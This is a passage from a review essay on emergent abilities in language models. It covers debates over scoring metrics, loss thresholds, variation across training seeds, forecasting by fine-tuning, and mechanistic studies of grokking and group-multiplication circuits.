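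Some researchers doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets one token wrong and is off by 7,000. A model that answers 9725 also gets one token wrong but is off by only 1. A metric that scores these answers equally may be smooth without being a good measure of how well the model adds.

### The BIG-bench survey

The public could not query the other model families in the dispute, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that an ability that really emerges in a model family should appear under every reasonable metric for the task. Using breakthroughness, which they call the emergence score, they found possible emergence under at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. Because they considered a high score only suggestive of emergence, they also checked a list of emergent abilities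 that Wei had labelled by hand. Those abilities appeared under only four metrics, and two of the four accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The two metrics are exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. They use the second metric to answer the argument from classification tasks. Suppose a question has two options, and successive models give the correct one a probability of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. The grade jumps from 0 to 1 between the second and third models, though the probability rises by only 0.02. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24 between the same two models.

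The example works less well for a whole benchmark. If different questions cross the halfway mark at different model sizes, the average grade rises gradually even though the grade on each question jumps suddenly. The average rises sharply only if many questions jump at about the same size, and the metric alone does not explain why they would.

The 92% figure also needs to be compared with the share of all tasks scored by exact match or multiple-choice grade. If these metrics scored most tasks, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task. They also tested the effect of the metric directly by using the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. This is better evidence because only the metric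 changes, but the sample is small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, and say that one of them did not look emergent under the original metric either.

Chance could also explain some apparent jumps, according to the survey. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at around a million, although these figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough for some curves to look like breakthroughs by luck, especially under a formula that can give a four-point fluctuation a score of 40.

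### Artificial jumps in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to create jumps on purpose. They chose image-processing networks because they knew of no reports of abrupt transitions there.

In one experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. As the networks grew, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. The researchers then scored the networks by the share of test images with an error below a chosen cutoff, and for some cutoffs this score stayed low and then rose sharply. In another experiment, networks of the type used in language models learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose with size, but when the networks had to classify every character in a sequence correctly to get a point, their scores appeared to jump. A third family of networks gave the same result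 on handwritten digits.

These experiments come close to providing the known negative cases that research on emergence usually lacks. The experimenters could see that the network's error changed smoothly, so if emergence means a sudden change in underlying performance, the jump in the new score is a false positive. They chose the scores to produce this result, though, so the experiments show that such false positives are possible but not how often they occur in language models.

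Schaeffer and colleagues write that they are not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they accept that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further, with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments do not support that heading, because they did not forecast a large model's abilities from those of smaller ones.

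### The case for scoring whole answers

Wei replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thought that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add.

If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its chance of getting all ten tokens of an answer right rises from 35% to 90%. The network may have improved gradually, but for a person who needs complete answers, a tool that usually failed now usually works. Whether this counts as emergence depends on whether the term refers to a sudden change inside the network or in what people can do with it. The objection that exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden weakens the inference from a jump in scores to a sudden change in the network, but it does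 not show that useful performance improved gradually.

Wei also said that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the jumps in exact-match scores, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. A forecaster would have to extrapolate the loss from small models to a large one and then convert the predicted loss into a score. This conversion is difficult because, where the curve is steep, a small error in p, the probability of getting each token right, becomes a large error in the score. With ten tokens, predicting a p of 0.85 when the true value is 0.95 means forecasting a score of 20% for a model that will get 60%.

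His third argument was that some jumps remain when the metric changes. On a task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Berti and colleagues also list modified arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and French-to-English translation as tasks where performance jumps under metrics that give partial credit.

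Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others, because a metric can give partial credit and still exaggerate small changes. Jacob Steinhardt's evidence of a jump in French–English translation, for example, uses BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the model's translation with those in a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. The standard version of BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word translation, because it looks for matching runs of four words. The kink in the loss for phonetic transliteration is harder to dismiss, because loss does not exaggerate small changes in this way.

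Wei also answered two objections about the graphs. Some critics blamed the logarithmic horizontal axis, so he replotted the arithmetic results on a linear one, and the spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters remained. Others argued that the curve would be smooth if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. He accepted that this might be true, but replied that researchers still could not predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. This defence drops the claim that the change is instantaneous.

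### Judgements from 2025 and 2026

Later accounts of the 2022 jumps usually include the objection to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities, but describes their suddenness as contested. Berti and colleagues accept that the choice of metric matters but reject the conclusion that it explains everything, citing work in which sharp transitions persist in continuous measures such as loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues criticise both camps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), arguing that training runs with different random seeds can produce either a jump or a smooth curve on the same task.

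Sun and Wang (2025), the largest survey that Berti and colleagues discuss, analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, all from a public leaderboard. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition described in the 2022 definition. Scores changed continuously with size, sometimes in waves, and on some of the harder benchmarks they declined among the largest models.

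This is good evidence that size alone does not produce a common threshold across the models people use, but weaker evidence against jumps within a family. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to improve on the same arithmetic benchmark at different sizes, and pooling many such families would make their separate jumps look like gradual improvement. Sun and Wang's statistical model partly accounted for differences in architecture, but models on a leaderboard also differ in their training data and in how developers refined them afterwards.

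The philosopher Vladimír Havlík is among the writers who think the argument about metrics is irrelevant. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that a network's abilities are emergent because they arise from the interaction of many simple components and belong to the network as a whole. For example, a network recognises cats through values spread across all its layers, and no single artificial neuron has the ability. Krakauer and colleagues ask for more than Havlík does, because they require a new and shorter description. On Havlík's view, neither a smooth curve nor a jump is evidence about whether an ability is emergent. Few if any abilities of trained networks would fail his criterion, and the same is true of the complex-systems definition that CSET describes.

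## Jumps checked against training loss and repeated runs

An apparent jump may have causes other than how answers are scored. Parameter count may be a poor measure of how much a model has learned, a single training run may be lucky or unlucky, and a large model may simply make better use of the examples in its prompt. Researchers have tested these explanations by plotting performance against training loss instead of parameter count, repeating training runs, and changing the prompt.

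### Ability plotted against loss

A small model can beat a much larger one if it trains on more or better text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) cite Meta's LLaMA-13B, which can outscore the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam. They therefore plotted scores against pre-training loss, which is a model's loss on the general text it learns from before any training for specific tasks.

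Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, because losses on different texts are not comparable. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The 12 test sets covered six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese.

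Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. On eight test sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these four.

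Du and colleagues then redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower pre-training loss. If η is the threshold and L the loss, their formula for the score above chance is:

Score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here f(L) rises as L falls. The formula also implies a threshold in model size. For a fixed number of training tokens, scaling laws give the loss of a model with N parameters as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants. This loss reaches η when N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

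If η is 2.2, α is 0.5 and L∞ is 1.8, the ability appears at 6.25 times N₀. If training on less text raises L∞ to 2.0, the ability appears at 25 times N₀, and if L∞ is above 2.2, no model trained on that amount of text will have it. The same loss threshold can therefore correspond to different model sizes, which may partly explain why model families improve at different sizes.

To test the metric objection, Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints by the probability each model gave to the correct option. This score also stayed flat until the same loss, then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that the early improvement did not reflect any knowledge of the answers. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on every option gets 0.75. A model can therefore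 halve its error without learning anything about the questions. The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold.

This weakens the case that jumps vanish under smoother metrics, since a metric can improve smoothly while the ability being tested is still missing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They used a different model family, OpenLLaMA, and still saw emergence on MMLU and on a test of common-sense questions when they scored the models by probability.

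These graphs, however, show a bend more than a jump. Scores rise above chance at a particular loss and then climb gradually. The agreement of four tests on a loss of 2.2 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one test is a translation of another and the other two are similar exams.

The loss value of 2.2 is meaningful only for this set of models, since loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models on a shared public text. Snell and colleagues measured loss on the same held-out web text for two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data, and the second version still began to improve earlier on MMLU. Measuring loss on a shared text may therefore not give a threshold that applies to every model.

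The verbal definition is also very broad. An untrained network has a very high loss and can't answer trivia questions, so trivia would count as an emergent ability if the comparison started there. Du and colleagues exclude trivia in practice because their graphs start at a loss where the models already know some. The same problem arises when models are compared by size, starting from a one-parameter model.

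### Repeated training runs

Training involves chance because a number called the random seed determines the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so their results don't show whether another seed would have given a different result.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether small networks learn methods that work beyond the lengths they were trained on. They trained networks from 250 seeds at each size on a counting task and from 200 seeds on an addition task. In the counting task, the network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out the sequence from one to the other. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and was tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and was tested on numbers of 40.

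At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, with few in between. A graph with one run per size therefore appears to jump when one model is from the low group and the next is from the high group. This is why some seeds gave curves with high breakthroughness and others gave nearly straight lines.

This can happen even while the odds of success change smoothly. In an invented example, a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and researchers train 200 networks at each of five sizes.

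| Model size | Successful runs | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 70 of 200 (35%) | 35% | 5% |
| 4 | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | 45% | 5% |
| 5 (largest) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 56% | 90% |

The chance of success and the mean each rise by a constant amount per step. The median jumps from 5% to 90% at the last step because successful runs become the majority there. Someone who tested only a typical model at each size would conclude that the ability needs the largest size, though one in ten of the smallest models has it.

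If the researchers trained only one network per size, about 36% of the possible curves would show a single clean jump. About 54% would drop at least once from one size to the next, and 10% would stay flat. A published curve that goes up and down may therefore be a sign of chance, but a clean jump does not rule chance out.

In the real addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues tracked the most common score instead of the median, and it rose abruptly. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. Between two and three layers, however, a group of highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this jump as marking the minimum capacity the task requires. On the counting task, single-layer networks did poorly on the longer sequences at every width, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths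 they were trained on.

Network size can impose a real threshold, but training only one network per size may misplace it. The smallest network that can learn a method may be much smaller than the smallest one that usually learns it. Under the 2022 definition, claiming that addition emerges at the larger size would be a false positive.

Repeated runs can also explain a fall in scores. As Zhao and colleagues made the counting networks wider, average accuracy first dropped and then recovered. The successful runs improved throughout, but the average dropped because fewer runs succeeded.

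Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the largest loss on any one of its tokens, which changes smoothly as the network's predictions change. The scores still fell into two groups, so exact-match scoring had not created the split. This suggests that a network either has the method or lacks it, so a smoother metric will not always turn a jump into a gradual rise.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so it is harder to say how much of this applies to such models. Zhao and colleagues instead took two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained each model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, and repeated this with up to 80 different sets of random values.

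When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or above, and above 20% they all scored at roughly chance or better. The larger model consistently did so at 10%. A score near zero on a four-option exam is worse than guessing and means the model did not produce a valid option. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether they followed the exam's format. The split also appeared in models that were already fully pre-trained, so it is only indirect evidence about training from scratch.

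These results partly conflict with the idea that loss determines ability. Du and colleagues found that models at the same loss perform alike. Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of ordinary training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, even though MMLU results fell into separate clusters. If two runs have almost the same loss and only one has the ability, a loss threshold cannot fully explain the ability.

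Differences between the tests may explain this. The counting and addition problems were longer than anything in the training data, and Berti and colleagues report that the link between loss and ability can break down completely when test material differs from training material. Du and colleagues also had only three large models, too few to reveal a split among runs.

### Learning from the prompt

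In-context learning is the ability to work out a task from solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Lu and colleagues asked in 2023 whether reported emergent abilities are only in-context learning combined with instruction following. If so, a large model that starts to interpret proverbs, do sums and answer exam questions may have acquired one general skill at using prompts, and listing these as separate emergent abilities would count the same change many times.

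Whether evidence for in-context learning refutes emergence depends on how emergence is defined. Berti and colleagues list "Emergent abilities are in-context learning" among the definitions in use and attribute it to a tacit consensus in the media. Under that definition, the evidence would confirm emergence, but it would be an objection for anyone who thinks that a jump in arithmetic scores shows a new ability at arithmetic.

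Testing whether in-context learning explains a jump in scores requires separating the task from the help in the prompt. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends comparing three conditions: a prompt with solved examples, a prompt with instructions only, and a prompt with neither. Researchers also need to compare models with and without training in following instructions. If scores jump only when the prompt contains examples, the jump is evidence about how the model uses examples. If they also jump in a model with no instruction training and no examples in the prompt, in-context learning can't explain the jump.

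Removing the examples can also hide an ability. A model may know the answer to an exam question but reply with a paragraph when the scorer expects a letter. Format problems can push scores close to zero, as they did for some Qwen2.5 models. A fair comparison would therefore check whether the replies are valid answers before checking whether they are correct.

Du and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt for all four of the tests with a threshold at 2.2, so their graphs alone don't show whether the rise comes from knowledge of the subject or skill at using examples. But they also gave examples on four of the tests where scores improved from the start, including RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, so including examples isn't enough to produce a flat stretch followed by a rise. They suspect that scores stay flat at first on some tests because the questions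 are harder.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a particular task, offers another comparison because the model no longer has to infer the task from a prompt. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on MMLU and GSM8K and found that the weakest ones still scored near the bottom of the scale. Scores rose only beyond a certain point, though earlier than with prompting. This suggests that poor use of examples isn't the only obstacle for weak models.

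### Forecasts from fine-tuned models

Snell and colleagues used this earlier rise to forecast when a larger model would improve without fine-tuning. They described each curve with a formula that is flat and then becomes a straight slope:

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pre-training loss, B is the flat score, A is the steepness of the slope, and E is the loss at which the slope begins. Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models could start to do the task, and more fine-tuning examples raised it further. If D is the number of examples, E followed this pattern:

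E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Fitting the two formulas together to the scores of many fine-tuned checkpoints gives the constants k, α and C. A forecaster can then extrapolate from thousands of fine-tuning examples down to the handful that fit in a prompt, and so predict the loss at which a model will start to do the task from a prompt alone.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formulas to the smallest model's checkpoints and used the two larger models to find the true starting point. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and the grammar test CoLA. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their standard for success.

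Snell and colleagues then removed the better checkpoints to see how early a forecast could work. They measured the lead as the training compute of the first model to show the ability, divided by that of the best model used in the earliest successful forecast. The lead was 4.3 times for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, a later forecast based on more data narrowly failed, so this lead depends partly on luck. They contrast these leads with the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported when forecasting abilities that small models already had to some degree.

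A margin of 0.1 in loss may also be less precise than it sounds. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve programming problems in the APPS benchmark. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that the improvement would begin at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. In this case, a difference of 0.15 in loss corresponds to a model more than four times as large. Nobody can check the forecast unless Meta trains a model of that size on the same data.

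The results also involve some hindsight, because Snell and colleagues compared several formulas on the same four tasks they used to measure accuracy. A stricter test would fix the formula first and then forecast new tasks. They took a modest step in this direction by forecasting the performance of the two OpenLLaMA versions on MMLU, and correctly predicted that the second version would improve first.

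A successful forecast gives the jump marker some support, because data from a smaller model would be unlikely to locate the starting point if it were just noise in the larger models' scores. But the forecast does not show that the change is sharp. The formula has a built-in corner, so it produces a value for E even when fitted to a gentle curve. Snell and colleagues chose the formula because it gives a definite starting point, and they note that earlier work had fitted scores well with a smooth exponential curve.

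Forecasting is a bigger problem for definitions that require unpredictability. Wei and colleagues required that an emergent ability not be predictable by simple extrapolation from smaller models. Snell and colleagues' work is consistent with a narrow reading of this requirement, because they fine-tuned the small models and extrapolated from the results rather than from the flat line of prompted scores. But their forecasts contradict the broader claim that nobody could predict the ability from small models, for the four tasks they tested.

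On the broad reading, MMLU performance would also have stopped being emergent once someone found a way to forecast it, even though no model had changed. The surprise test had the same problem with the flocking program. A definition based on absence and presence avoids this problem, because a forecast that an ability will appear is correct only if the ability does appear.

Two gaps limit how developers could use the method. First, nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the starting point. It may bring out an ability that is already there or speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused. Second, Snell and colleagues gave ranges for the starting point but did not repeat the pre-training to measure the chance that a large training run succeeds. If success varies between seeds, a useful forecast would have to give that chance as well as the score a successful run gets.

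### The 2026 checks

Zhilin Zhao combines several of these precautions into four checks that a claim of emergence should pass. He starts by observing that an ability score depends on the choice of model series, question set and scoring rule. Changing any of them can create or remove a jump.

The metric check replaces exact-match scoring with a continuous score where possible. The slice check separates easy questions from hard ones. The prompt check varies the wording and removes the solved examples. The mechanism check tests for a change inside the network that explains the new behaviour, including in progress measures that change before the score does.

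The slice check tests whether opposing trends on easy and hard questions cancel out in the overall score, an explanation that the other experiments leave open. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* grouped questions by difficulty and found that scores on hard questions first fell and then rose with scale. Scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. The two patterns at first cancelled each other out. In the invented figures below, half of the questions are easy and half are hard.

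| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 (largest) | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |

The overall score stays flat until the largest model. The two separate scores change at every step, although both still rise a good deal at the end. Splitting the questions therefore explains the flat part of the curve better than it explains the rise.

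The first three checks need ground truth about the questions, which usually exists. A metric check needs the correct answers. A prompt check needs the correct answers and a rule for recognising a valid reply. A slice check needs the correct answers and a measure of difficulty, preferably one not based on the same models' scores, since sorting questions by those scores could create patterns by chance. None of the three needs a list of systems known to have emergent abilities.

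These checks don't use such a list, so they can rule out rival explanations but can't confirm emergence. They can also mislead, because a Brier score may improve while a model learns nothing about the questions, and a prompt without examples may fail to reveal a model's knowledge. None of the four checks involves repeated training, so a lucky training run could pass the first three.

The mechanism check is the most demanding. Zhilin Zhao counts an ability as mechanistically emergent if it depends on an internal mechanism that is qualitatively different from the one in smaller models. He asks for evidence from interventions, such as disabling part of the network to see whether the ability disappears. Such an experiment can show that a part matters even if researchers haven't first agreed about emergence. But deciding whether the mechanism is qualitatively different requires a standard for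 comparing mechanisms, and researchers are most likely to have one for simple tasks where they can fully work out the network's method.

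## Changes inside the network

Zhilin Zhao includes a mechanism check as one of four precautions, but Krakauer and colleagues make a change of mechanism part of the definition of emergence. They require a shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour, and in a language model they look for that description inside the network. The model must succeed at a task and have formed new internal variables that summarise many small details and account for the success.

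Krakauer and colleagues consider a jump in scores neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. If a program works only when it is complete, its performance leaps when a programmer adds the last control loop, but they would not call that leap emergent. They suspect that training on vast amounts of text may program a language model in a similar way. A sudden rise in arithmetic scores could then mean only that training had added the last piece of a routine.

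### Five conditions and two kinds of system

Krakauer and colleagues write that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- **Scaling.** Adding more components of a generic kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly as a control variable such as temperature changes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
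- **Compression.** The system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- **Novel bases.** The system finds a set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet", in which it encodes regularities.
- **Generalisation.** Capabilities that the system gains from one task help it to solve different tasks.

The list has no thresholds, and "at least some" could mean one condition or four. It does exclude some evidence, such as double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Krakauer and colleagues reject some researchers' proposal that this is a case of emergence, because ordinary linear regression can produce the same curve. They are more persuaded by unpublished work in which the statistics of a network's weights change form at the peak of the curve, because that is a change in how the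 network encodes its input.

They also distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, complex behaviour comes from many simple parts that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or selected its atoms for that purpose. A "knowledge-in" system, such as an organism, an economy or a language model, takes its structure from a complex environment, and adaptation adjusts its parts individually. Good performance is weaker evidence of emergence in a knowledge-in system, because training may have produced it directly. A claim of emergence in such a system therefore has to describe the small-scale mechanism as well as the overall behaviour.

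Few claims about language models meet this standard. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like a compressed model of the game. But a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. The criterion is easier to apply to a network whose method researchers have worked out from input to output.

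### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a small one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. The task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The sum of 100 and 50, for example, is 37, because counting starts again at 0 after 112. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

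The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on unseen sums, so it had memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking and first reported it in 2022.

By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues recovered the following method for adding a and b:

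1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. It combines the two points with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the counting restarts at 113 automatically.
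3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

The last step matters because one circle barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the correct answer at frequency 14, but its scores at the five frequencies are 1.00, −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. With equal weights, these add up to 1.4, while the correct answer's scores add up to 5.

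The weights provide part of the evidence for this account. The connections from the network's 512 hidden neurons to its outputs consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The remainder is under 0.55% of the total size. For 433 of the neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity.

Regular patterns can exist in a network without affecting its output, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. They replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, which left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that assigns equal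 probability to all 113 answers. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the patterns alone, because the results would have been different if the proposed frequencies were wrong.

### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure changes gradually during training, starting before the visible jump. Nanda and colleagues derived two such measures from the recovered method and calculated them at earlier points in the same training run.

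Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the outputs. It falls as the circle method becomes good enough to work alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those five frequencies are removed. Removing them raises the loss only slightly if the network answers from memory, because memorised answers do not depend on a few frequencies. Excluded loss rises when the network begins to use the circle method even for sums it has memorised.

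| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

The circuit for the circle method, meaning the part of the network that carries it out, formed over about 8,000 epochs in which the test results hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later jump to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the parameters. The circle method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers once the circuit could replace them. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay vanished, and the losses on training and test sums fell sharply together.

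A test at epoch 9,000 would have suggested that the network could not add unseen numbers. That conclusion is correct about whether the network can do so reliably, but it is a false negative about whether a general method has formed inside it. Knowing the mechanism lets researchers tell these two situations apart, giving them a ground truth that scores alone do not provide.

Both measures rely on hindsight, however, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by studying the finished network. They write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work and applies only to small networks on this task.

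### The five conditions applied to modular addition

Krakauer and colleagues do not assess this network. The verdicts below come from comparing their list with the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, and do not appear in either paper.

| Condition | Evidence from the network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The network stayed the same size throughout the main experiment | Untested |
| Criticality | Test loss fell suddenly, but the circuit formed gradually | Partly met |
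| Compression | Five frequencies explain 95% of the variation in the outputs | Met |
| Novel bases | The network encodes numbers as sines and cosines, which nobody gave it | Met |
| Generalisation | The network solves unseen sums, but only of the same kind | Not met |

The evidence of compression is the strongest. The network has about 226,000 parameters, yet a formula with five frequencies and one coefficient for each closely reproduces its outputs. Replacing the real outputs with the formula's lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula is the kind of short description that predicts well, which Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

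Criticality is harder to judge because training time is an odd control variable. A physicist can heat water and cool it again, but training only moves forward. The amount of training data is a better analogue of temperature, since researchers can raise or lower it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports a relevant test of one account of grokking. The account treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one that weight decay favours. Its proponents used it to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to poor test results when training continues on too little data, and experiments then confirmed the prediction. This is stronger evidence for two competing mechanisms than any measure fitted to a finished run.

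In machine learning, "generalisation" usually means success on new examples, which this network clearly achieves. The generalisation condition on Krakauer and colleagues' list is more demanding. It requires success on tasks or in situations that differ qualitatively from earlier ones, and there is no evidence that the network could use its circles for another problem.

Knowledge-in systems also pose a difficulty. Training rewarded correct sums, so addition was the target from the start, and Krakauer and colleagues would be unlikely to call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it. The circular representation is a better candidate for emergence, because the training data contained only numbers and answers, with no instruction to use trigonometry. Whether even this well-understood network shows emergence therefore depends on how many conditions researchers require and whether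 they are asking about the ability to add or the method behind it.

### Two explanations of the same network

Using a recovered mechanism as ground truth assumes that the researchers recovered the right one, and a closely related task gives reason for caution. Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining its members that meets certain conditions. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form another group, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Networks trained to predict the combined reordering also grok.

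Bilal Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of how a small network performs group multiplication, using an extension of the Fourier analysis that works for modular addition. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) replicated their setup exactly for permutations of five and six items and reached completely different conclusions.

Stander and colleagues noticed that almost every neuron received only a few distinct input values. Each value corresponded to one coset, a class of reorderings such as those that put a given card in a given position.

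The simplest neurons track whether a reordering is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Combining two reorderings gives an even result if both are even or both are odd, and an odd result otherwise. In one type of neuron, the first input contributes +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the second input's signs are reversed. The contributions cancel when the two inputs match. When the first is even and the second odd, they add up to 2 and the neuron fires. In the opposite case they add up to −2, which the network turns into 0, so a second neuron with reversed signs is needed to detect that case. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons of this kind.

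Other neurons track individual cards. One neuron, for example, might test whether card 1 ends up in position 5. It gives the first reordering a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where that reordering sends card 1. It gives the second reordering a value from the same set, with the sign reversed, depending on which position that reordering moves to position 5. The two values sum to zero only if the two positions are the same, which means that card 1 ends up in position 5. The neuron fires when the sum is positive and copies with reversed signs fire when it is negative, so any firing means that card 1 is somewhere else. Testing each of the five cards against each of the five positions takes 25 tests, and the results identify the combined reordering.

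Stander and colleagues tested the properties of their proposed circuit with causal experiments. They also wrote that, even in a setting this simple, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". The two teams disagreed about the algorithm of a small network, even though both could inspect every weight and mathematicians fully understand the task.

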